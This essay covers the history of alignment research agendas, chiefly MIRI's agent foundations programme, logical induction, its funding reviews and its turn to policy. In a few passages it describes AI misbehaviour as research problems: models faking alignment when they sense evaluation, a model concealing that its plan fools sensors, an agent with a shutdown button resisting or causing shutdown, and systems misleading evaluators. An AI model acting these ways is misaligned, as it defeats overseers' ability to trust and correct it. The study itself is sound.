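# How individual champions kept alignment research agendas alive, and what that did to the field

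## What an agenda and a champion are, and why alignment research has relied on conviction

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers disagree about which problem matters most and how to attack it, and the field has grown largely as a set of separate research programmes. In several cases, one researcher or a handful kept a programme going for years while most colleagues doubted it would work. Four of these programmes are agent foundations, the full reverse engineering of neural networks, AI safety via debate, and eliciting latent knowledge.

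In alignment research, an agenda is a programme with a stated problem, a favoured approach and an explanation of how success would make AI safer. The explanation needs as much scrutiny as the technical work. A theorem about ideal reasoners doesn't make any actual system safer by itself, so somebody has to explain how it would lead to one that is, and colleagues can admire the theorem while rejecting that explanation.

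A champion is a researcher who keeps working on, arguing for and recruiting to an agenda while most informed colleagues doubt it. Innovation researchers have used the word since Donald Schön's *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), an article about the resistance that inventors met in business and the military. Eckhardt and Wagner reviewed 85 articles on innovation champions and found a lack of research on champions' negative traits, so this literature is a poor guide to the harm a mistaken champion does.

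The colleagues' doubt is part of the definition. Someone who works hard on an agenda that everybody already thinks is promising is not a champion, and a champion stops being one if the others come to agree, even if their own view hasn't changed. Colleagues can doubt an agenda without doubting the person pursuing it. Paul Christiano, for example, thinks the safety community undervalues the kind of work he does, yet he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026.

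A pivot is a declared change in what a team mainly works on. In December 2025, for example, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had made a "strategic pivot" over the previous year. Teams also drift without announcing it, and outsiders then struggle to tell when the change happened, let alone why.

### Credence and working commitment

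A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, here usually that an agenda will succeed. A working commitment is the decision to pursue an agenda fully for a time. Observers easily confuse the two, because a researcher who gives up all other work for an agenda looks sure it will succeed.

Suppose a violinist is one of ten finalists for a single seat in an orchestra. She thinks the finalists are about equally good, so she gives herself a 10% chance. She still practises six hours a day until the audition and turns down other engagements. If a friend offered her an even bet on the result, she would sensibly bet against herself. Working this hard is consistent with expecting to lose, because practising less would lower her chance further.

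Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, and returned in 2026 to run it, has published numbers of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still made the agenda his main focus for the next six months and asked others to join. He expects that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that working now makes success significantly more likely. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that a few years of ARC's work would lower the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, say from 20% to 19.6%.

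On this reasoning, the work is worth about Δp × V, where Δp is how much it raises the chance of success and V is how much success would reduce the risk. The commitment makes sense if the same effort would achieve less elsewhere. To use invented figures, suppose success would halve a 20% risk, so that V is 10 percentage points. Raising the chance of success by 4 points would then reduce the risk by 0.4 points, the full amount in Christiano's example. A project that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth more than a safer one if V is large enough.

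But both quantities are guesses, and a champion is badly placed to make them objectively. Geoffrey Irving, the main champion of debate, described a common error to Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. In his view, safety researchers at AI companies tell themselves that they alone pursue a particular agenda and must therefore stay with it, when the company would probably make up for some of the lost work if they left. They therefore overestimate Δp. The objection has less force against ARC. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a catalogue of alignment research, lists the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers on ARC's current line of work. It is not obvious who would take over if Christiano stopped.

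The words "for a time" in the definition also matter, because a commitment with no checkpoint can outlast almost any evidence against it. Christiano has a rough checkpoint for ARC's approach, since he thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### Why evidence seldom settles the choice of agenda

Alignment researchers cannot build rival designs and compare them, as engineers usually can, because the systems that worry them most, AIs more capable than humans across the board, do not exist yet. They can only experiment on weaker models. Irving told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" once models surpass their human supervisors, at the point where present experiments stop being informative.

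Irving's example was Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and then trained it on poetry as well. It still answered factual questions acceptably, but it readily wrote vile poems. This is a single anecdote about an old model, and Irving grants that better models may well generalise better, but he objects to relying on that. By his account, he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, sketched out this disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that good behaviour in training would carry over as models grew, and the two still disagree several generations of models later.

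Another reason good results on present models are ambiguous is that a dangerous model could produce them too. Christiano points out that AI systems already know when someone is evaluating them, and that an AI that merely wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned.

Even the present state of things is in dispute. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. One commenter on his post found the figure baffling, since Christiano also writes that today's models are not aligned with human intent: how could methods that already fail be 70–80% likely to hold? Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without its taking over. The two were looking at the same models and had set the bar at very different heights. (Christiano added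 that takeover could happen even if the methods hold in principle, through poor implementation.)

Track records offer little help in choosing an agenda. The founders of Resolution, a research nonprofit that Irving and others started in 2026, concede that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. Irving also told Reed that developers who train a weak model notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may leave no second attempt. Researchers therefore have to choose an agenda before the decisive evidence can exist.

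Researchers have some evidence to help them choose between agendas. A conjecture can turn out to be false, and a method that fails on a small network is unlikely to work on a much larger one. But researchers learn more from failure on present systems than from success, because a method that works now may not work on future systems. A champion can nearly always respond to a disappointing result by saying that the real test will come with later systems, and sometimes the champion is right. Personal conviction has therefore had a lot of influence on what the field works on.

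### The four agendas and where they stand in late 2026

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it is for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals while being part of the world it reasons about. Textbook models of rational choice put the agent outside its environment, as a chess player is outside the board. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world and cannot hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. Researchers tried to build the missing theory, for instance of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not yet proved. The main champions of this work were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI has since turned to policy. According to its research page, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, it now focuses on trying to halt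 the development of increasingly general AI. Soares, now MIRI's president, remains alarmed and told Fortune that he had stopped saving for retirement, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Work on agent foundations continues on a smaller scale elsewhere, and Resolution lists it among the areas it hopes to draw on.

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand fully how a neural network computes its outputs. Training produces a network's inner workings as a mass of numbers. Researchers hope to recover the algorithm from those numbers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They could then predict how a model will act in situations it has never met. The agenda's main champion is Chris Olah. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts how his team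 at OpenAI set out the basic claims in 2020, beginning with the idea that networks are built from "features". The agenda has grown far beyond its founder, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. Two leading teams have nevertheless lowered their aim. Google DeepMind's team did so in 2025, and Anthropic's explained a similar shift on December 3, 2026, in Lindsey's post *Interpretability team priorities update*. Others are continuing. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire has become more hopeful, and he argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most individual neurons after all.

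Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the problem as rewarding good behaviour correctly when humans can no longer judge it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, under rules that make honest and accurate answers the winning strategy. The best-known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains an error neither debater can find. According to the institute's summary of the 2025 work, the missing pieces still include a solution to this problem, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies. Irving was the institute's chief scientist until he left for Resolution, where debate is one of several approaches, "all of which could fail", according to the founders.

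Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human evaluator would believe. For example, a model might know that its plan will leave every sensor reading normal while something has gone badly wrong. Its supervisors want it to tell them this, but ordinary training may reward it for giving the answer that matches the sensors. Christiano is the main champion, and ARC has since recast the agenda as a search for heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproved accounts of why a computation behaves as it does that can be used to estimate its behaviour. According to Shallow Review, the current target is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on many samples would. An explanation of why a model answers truthfully in training might reveal that it does so only when it believes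 it is in training. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever a network does, but he gives less than even odds that they can be found without much more difficulty than training the network took.

### What can become of an agenda

Asking whether an agenda "succeeded" is of little use while none of the four has reached its original goal. It is more informative to ask what became of it, and there are five main possibilities:

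- Its champion continues it, as Irving does with debate.
- Other people continue it after the champion has moved on or taken up something else.
- Researchers reformulate it, keeping the purpose and replacing the technical problem, as ARC did with ELK.
- Researchers reduce it to a smaller goal, keeping the tools and some of the skills. Pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever one can learn from a model's internals to solve specific safety tasks, is the clearest case.
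- Researchers drop it.

Reformulating an agenda and reducing it can look alike from outside, since both bring a new vocabulary and a new list of projects. One way to tell them apart is to ask what complete success would achieve. Christiano believes that if ARC found its explanations, the result would transform alignment, as he had hoped ELK would. A pragmatic interpretability team that solved every task on its list would still not know how the network works.

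An agenda can also meet several of these fates at once in different places, as full reverse engineering has. A claim that work was dropped has to specify which work. MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes Soares writing in December 2020 that a research effort had "largely failed". He meant a programme MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI continued to support agent foundations, on a smaller scale, in the two years after he wrote this.

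Judging what conviction did in each case requires knowing what the champion believed and said, what evidence arrived, and what changed in response. Statements made before the evidence arrived are more reliable than recollections, because people tend to remember having been less sure than they were. Private belief and public advocacy may also differ, and only the advocacy leaves a reliable record. The relevant evidence can come from outside the agenda as well as from its own results. Lindsey explains the change at Anthropic partly by a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and partly by a fear that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unverbalised. Someone could accept both reasons and remain just as confident in full reverse engineering, yet stop working on it because the alternatives had become more valuable.

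## Agent foundations at MIRI: how an unpopular agenda was started and funded

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and did little technical research for most of its first twelve years. Its staff wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit and taught people to reason better. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said in 2012 that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, plus exceptional mathematicians who worried about AI. The institute had been trying to attract both.

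Early in 2013 MIRI took its present name, handed its conference and training to others, and turned to mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for this in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, but did not cite a high chance of success. It argued that good strategic research was hard to buy, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that keeps humane values while it improves itself. It also argued that mathematicians can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, had read and commented on one draft within hours of MIRI's posting it. Workshops were also a cheap way to test the plan, at about $5,000 each. The first, with four participants in November 2012, had already produced a probabilistic logic that partly gets round Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define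 its own truth.

Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason in October 2013, when he and Muehlhauser defended their plans to three sceptics, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of that meeting. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to a careless AI project thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to be far more concerned with safety from the start.

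### Why the theory had to come first

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) was the fullest statement of the agenda. It began with the limits of testing. Two researchers had used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead found a circuit that used the board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If the researchers had simulated only the features of the board that seemed relevant, the search could not have found this trick. An AI more capable than its designers would find stranger ones, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

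Steinhardt had challenged Yudkowsky on this point at the 2013 meeting. Yudkowsky answered that ten thousand successful simulations tell you little about the one real case, which differs from them in ways that matter. Steinhardt thought a system careless enough to fail this way would not work well in the first place.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers can be justifiably confident in a system only if they know exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system will solve it. Designers can start defining the problem right away, though they can't learn why the system works until it exists.

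Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines every possible sequence of moves and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can search them all, but a programmer who has this description knows what a practical program is approximating and can explain why a shortcut is good. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence. They thought designers could not reliably aim a system at a goal without being able to describe, at least in idealised form, how it should reason about reaching that goal.

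They thought people might be able to build powerful AI without such a theory, but that nobody would be likely to align a system built that way. They granted that engineers often get things working before anyone understands them, and Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting that the quickest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So the success of deep learning doesn't refute their argument, though it makes it much harder to see who would apply the theory, and to what.

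Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that related specifically to alignment, that nobody could safely leave to an AI, and that few other people were studying. The last criterion made a problem's unpopularity a reason to work on it. Critics later treated the same lack of interest as evidence against the agenda.

### The problems on the list

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Suppose a box contains a complicated chain of levers and ramps that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. In standard probability theory, a reasoner who knows exactly how the machine works also knows which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner might have the full blueprint and still not have worked out which one. Any AI that considers the effects of running a program or carrying out a plan is in this position.

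In decision theory, the difficulty was defining what *would* happen if an agent took an action it will not in fact take. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary causal reasoning recommends defection. But the copies are bound to choose alike, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. An agent should take this into account, but it is hard to define what counts as a copy, since the other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language or behave the same way only 98% of the time.

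Soares and Fallenstein also asked how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be more intelligent. It would like to argue instead that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is sound because it works the same way. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof can't verify a successor that uses the same logic.

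A corrigible system lets people correct it. The toy version of the problem is an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects to score less after a shutdown, it has a reason to stop anyone pressing the button, and if it expects to score more, it has a reason to press the button itself. Researchers wanted preferences that would make the agent shut down when asked but give it no reason to cause or prevent the request. The best proposal at the time adjusted the agent's scores to make it indifferent to whether the button was pressed, but this was only a partial solution.

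### Logical induction

The agenda's strongest result concerns logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues published it in a long paper, *Logical Induction* (2016). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues followed with a short account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 and will buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a shared body of knowledge.

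A trader is a rule for buying and selling that a computer can follow in polynomial time, which roughly means quickly. On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value for each way of marking the sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with what the prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these markings, its total value never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit it.

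If a reasoner prices both φ and not-φ at 60 cents every day, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader will have to pay out $1 and makes 20 cents without risk. By repeating this daily, the trader can increase its profit without limit, so these prices violate the criterion. In a market that meets the criterion, the sum of the two prices must converge to $1.

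The criterion also forces a reasoner to learn from experience. Suppose the reasoner prices a long series of sentences, each stating that some distant digit of π is a 7, and the prover settles each one much later. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, and no quick calculation predicts which. If the reasoner keeps charging 30 cents, a trader can sell shares and, over a hundred settled bets, take in $30 and pay out about $10. If the trader starts with a budget of $50 and sells only when it could cover every open bet, even if all of them went against it, it can never lose more than $50, but its profits can grow without limit. Under the criterion, the price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, the sensible estimate for a digit that nobody has computed.

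Garrabrant and colleagues proved that some algorithm meets the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm merges the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and posts prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. Such a reasoner learns to predict theorems before the prover reaches them. It also comes to trust its own reasoning, which bears on the problem of successors. The work drew attention outside MIRI's circle. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described it as a major paper.

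Logical induction is of little direct use to an engineer. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no deadline. A reasoner could misprice φ and not-φ for a million days, lose $200,000 to the trader in the example, then correct its prices and still count as a logical inductor, because $200,000 is a limited profit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, since it has to simulate an ever-growing list of traders and search for prices that suit them all. It produces probabilities rather than decisions, and it provides no way to find out what a trained neural network believes. These limitations are partly excusable under the chess analogy, since no computer can search Shannon's full tree either. But chess programmers knew how to prune the tree, and in 2016 nobody could show a comparable route from logical induction to a working AI.

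### Embedded agency

In 2018 Abram Demski and Garrabrant restated the whole problem in *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series they published as a paper the following year. The idea was already in the 2014 agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein objected that the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, leaves the agent outside its environment. The model also rewards the agent for what it observes, so a capable enough agent would seize control of its own inputs.

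Demski and Garrabrant traced the separate puzzles to the single fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. It has to choose actions even though its choice is one of the facts about that world. It needs a useful model of a world too big for it to represent in full, and it needs successors that keep its goals. It must also stop its parts from working against it.

That last problem, which they called subsystem alignment, has the clearest link to machine learning, because a search for good solutions may turn up a component that pursues a wrong goal of its own. The restatement made it easier to see why one group was studying such different puzzles, but it did not bring the solutions closer to practical use.

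### Karnofsky's critique and the replies

The best-known early critique of the institute came in 2012, before its turn to mathematics. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He asked readers to imagine that it had built an extremely powerful AI with a goal it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for the goal's safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, arguing that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.

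Karnofsky thought it safer to build "tools" like Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. He put the chance at more than 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He also saw few ways for the institute to discover that it was failing. He concluded that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating, though he thought it should have some funding.

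Yudkowsky replied to the point about tools that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English, which a programmer must turn into an exact rule for choosing which suggestions to show. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, he argued, people may have no way to check the claim. If the programmers then reward answers that people find convincing, they give the system an incentive to mislead. Whether tools or agents were safer, working that out would take the same specialists. Muehlhauser conceded many of the organisational complaints and added that somebody would build agents because they are more useful than tools, as companies have since done.

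Muehlhauser also said that Karnofsky had misunderstood the research team's purpose, which was to develop general expertise in the consequences of AI designs, not to complete one particular theory. Karnofsky made the good point in reply that a broader mission gives donors less to check, so they should demand more evidence of general competence. His guess that the theory would prove irrelevant has also held up fairly well so far, as the founders of Resolution in effect concede.

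### The 2016 review

Four years later Karnofsky was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, and MIRI was asking it for money. Open Philanthropy found the work so hard to judge that it set up a review of the five results MIRI considered its most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Each of the four written papers was read by two of four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Steinhardt and Amodei. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

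They judged that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work the funder might support. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The clear exception was one paper that its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written.

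Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI, even though he and Olah champion other agendas and might be suspected of favouring their own approaches.

MIRI predicted before the reviews that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, a bad review is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time when there has been real progress and 95% of the time when there has not. Someone who starts at even odds should move only to 54% against progress after a bad review, but to 80% in favour after a rare favourable one. However, a group that has achieved nothing could make the same prediction.

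Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after declining to give roughly $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have met most of MIRI's need. It cited its own uncertainty, the value of some researchers thinking very differently from the rest, and MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem. The grant was also partly payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

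### Dewey's 10% and the larger grant

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that it would be alarming to build advanced AI without some description of what it was doing. But he knew of no case where a complete axiomatic theory had helped predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. If such theories were going to apply to advanced AI, he expected some of them to apply already. He also thought a promising agenda would have won more supporters among AI researchers.

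Given these doubts, he estimated that if people did little other alignment research, a mature version of the work would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he was roughly 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially Christiano's idea of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

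Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied that basic theory helps by showing which formal tools suit a problem, as Bayesian probability does in machine learning. He was concerned about early design choices that look minor but do great damage, such as the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws decades later. He did not expect every small bug to cause a catastrophe. A commenter also objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because far fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

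Dewey suspected that he and MIRI disagreed less about agent foundations than about whether anything else could work. This seems right, because a 20% chance is worth much more to someone who expects the alternatives to fail than to someone who expects one of them to succeed. Dewey still wanted to fund the work at about its existing scale, because a 10% chance was worth having and few others would fund it, but he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

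Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other grants in the field. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" of great value was much more robust. In effect, Open Philanthropy, like MIRI, committed to the research while thinking it had a low chance of success.

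### How MIRI could afford to disagree

MIRI could fund its work without persuading these critics. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in about $1.6 million, and for 2016 it expected up to $2 million without money from Open Philanthropy. It also had at least $2.4 million in reserve. The $500,000 grant was its largest to date but only its second-largest contribution, according to MIRI (2016), and it followed a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson. Smaller donors mattered too, and *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) invited them to have their gifts matched from a $1 million pool shared with nine other groups. The 2017 grant made MIRI less independent, since Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of its budget.

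The researchers also did not need approval from journals or university departments. They learned the agenda at MIRI's workshops and through its fellowships, and discussed results on its Agent Foundations forum and on LessWrong, the site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. This independence let them spend years on questions that no department would have hired them to study, but it also meant that their most frequent critics already shared most of their assumptions. Still, MIRI was open to disagreement at this stage. It gave Open Philanthropy a great deal of staff time and helped make the 2013 argument public.

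In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep its new results private by default. He feared that a better understanding of how minds work would help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share and how to explain it. The policy was mainly for a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017 and that later failed. Garrabrant and Demski went on publishing about agent foundations.

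This fear dated back to at least 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on their problems might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general. Publishing an idea is irreversible, whereas MIRI could always release a withheld result later.

But MIRI had gained a lot by publishing. Logical induction was among the five results in the 2016 review, but MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic assessed it. The review that led to the larger grant came only after MIRI began discussing the result publicly. Outsiders can also find mistakes in proofs or point out that someone solved the problem decades ago, and a group that rarely publishes gets less of this feedback. In 2013 MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because strangers such as Gowers would engage with it.

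The value of MIRI's secrecy depends on how important its ideas were to understanding intelligence, which MIRI and its critics had long disputed. If the ideas were fundamental to how intelligence works, publishing them could have been dangerous. If they had as little bearing on real AI systems as most of the reviewers thought, MIRI was giving up outside correction to protect ideas that few people could have misused. MIRI had already tried an arrangement with fewer drawbacks in 2016, when Dewey and Christiano reviewed the unpublished logical induction result in confidence. Regular private reviews by people who did not already share MIRI's view would have kept the ideas from spreading while allowing outsiders to point out if the research was going wrong.

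## Why MIRI stopped, and what became of agent foundations

MIRI gave up two research programmes that people often confuse. The first was a push, begun in 2017, to find a new way of building AI. MIRI's leaders lost hope in it in December 2020. The second, agent foundations, ran alongside that push and stayed at MIRI until the middle of 2024.

### The research push of 2017

MIRI had talked since 2015 about running several programmes at once, and by 2017 it could afford to. It began exploring new directions "while also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda", according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*.

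Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the fullest public description of the new work. Most modern AI comes from gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. The method works very well, but it doesn't explain how the finished network operates. MIRI wanted a different foundation, one that would apply just as broadly but produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. It did not have to be fast, and Soares warned that it would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. The team wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. They could therefore use good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

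MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders know little more than this, except that the two programmes were closely related. Soares told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. Both programmes aimed at what MIRI called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In Soares's example, the best mathematicians of 1700 got confused if they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can avoid this by using concepts developed later. Because the programmes had so much in common, the failure of the push was some evidence against agent foundations too.

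In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the work to end soon. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the project had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. Soares was frank about this, but because MIRI had kept the work secret, nobody outside could help work out which explanation was right.

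Soares thought the project was moving too slowly to be worth continuing, given how soon he thought AI might match human abilities across the board and how hard he thought alignment was. MIRI did not stop for lack of money. It took in about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and spent more that year than in any of the next four. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to new experiments.

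In the same announcement, MIRI named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, both part of agent foundations, as its most interesting public research of the year. Soares was therefore not announcing the end of the whole agenda.

### Looking for another plan

MIRI considered housing several approaches, or committing to a new one if it could find one with a real chance of working. During 2021 and 2022 its leaders looked for better plans and argued with other alignment researchers, and they continued to support both older programmes on a smaller scale. They did not find a technical plan they believed in.

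On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. The date left some readers unsure how much of the post he meant. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took him to be arguing that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a plan for alignment that could plausibly work. Ladish also read him as saying that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do this was to think in terms of dying with dignity.

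The odds of survival are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of surviving. If dignity is the base-2 logarithm of the odds, each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Improving the odds from 1:1000 to 1:500 adds as much dignity as improving them from 1:2 to 1:1, although the first raises the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point and the second by nearly 17 points. Anything that raises the log odds also raises the probability, so actions rank the same under either measure, but measuring in log odds changes how the work feels to someone who thinks the chance is tiny. Yudkowsky was in effect recommending full effort even if survival seemed very unlikely. Ladish doubted that the framing would help, because he found it demotivating and depressing.

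The five MIRI staff who had answered a survey the year before gave widely different estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

MIRI had not given up on new theoretical work either. From September 2022 a small, mostly inexperienced group worked there with Soares as an occasional mentor. In the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa, a member of the group, said they began by trying to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a point at which an AI's abilities extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not. They saw Soares one week in six, for about four hours a day. They typically took up a problem, found it intractable or not what they wanted, and abandoned it within days or months.

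Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the group because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. The group also shared little with outsiders, since they would first have had to work out which of their ideas came from his. When they did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa also blamed the group's inexperience, and did not think they could have expected to do better without Soares. This is one participant's account of one small project, but MIRI's critics would have predicted this sort of trouble from its secrecy.

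### Policy first, and the team's departure

When MIRI (2023) announced that Malo Bourgon had become its chief executive, it also said that technical research was no longer its top priority. In January 2024 Bourgon wrote that MIRI would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans and would explain the danger to a broad audience, with research as its third priority.

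Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers gave forecasts for human-level AI, with a median of nine years. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. At least one staff member dissented in writing, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

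A few months later MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and become independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had grown more pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. Management considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided it was best to part. A staff member said the leadership did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

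At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund communications and policy. As part of that work, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026.

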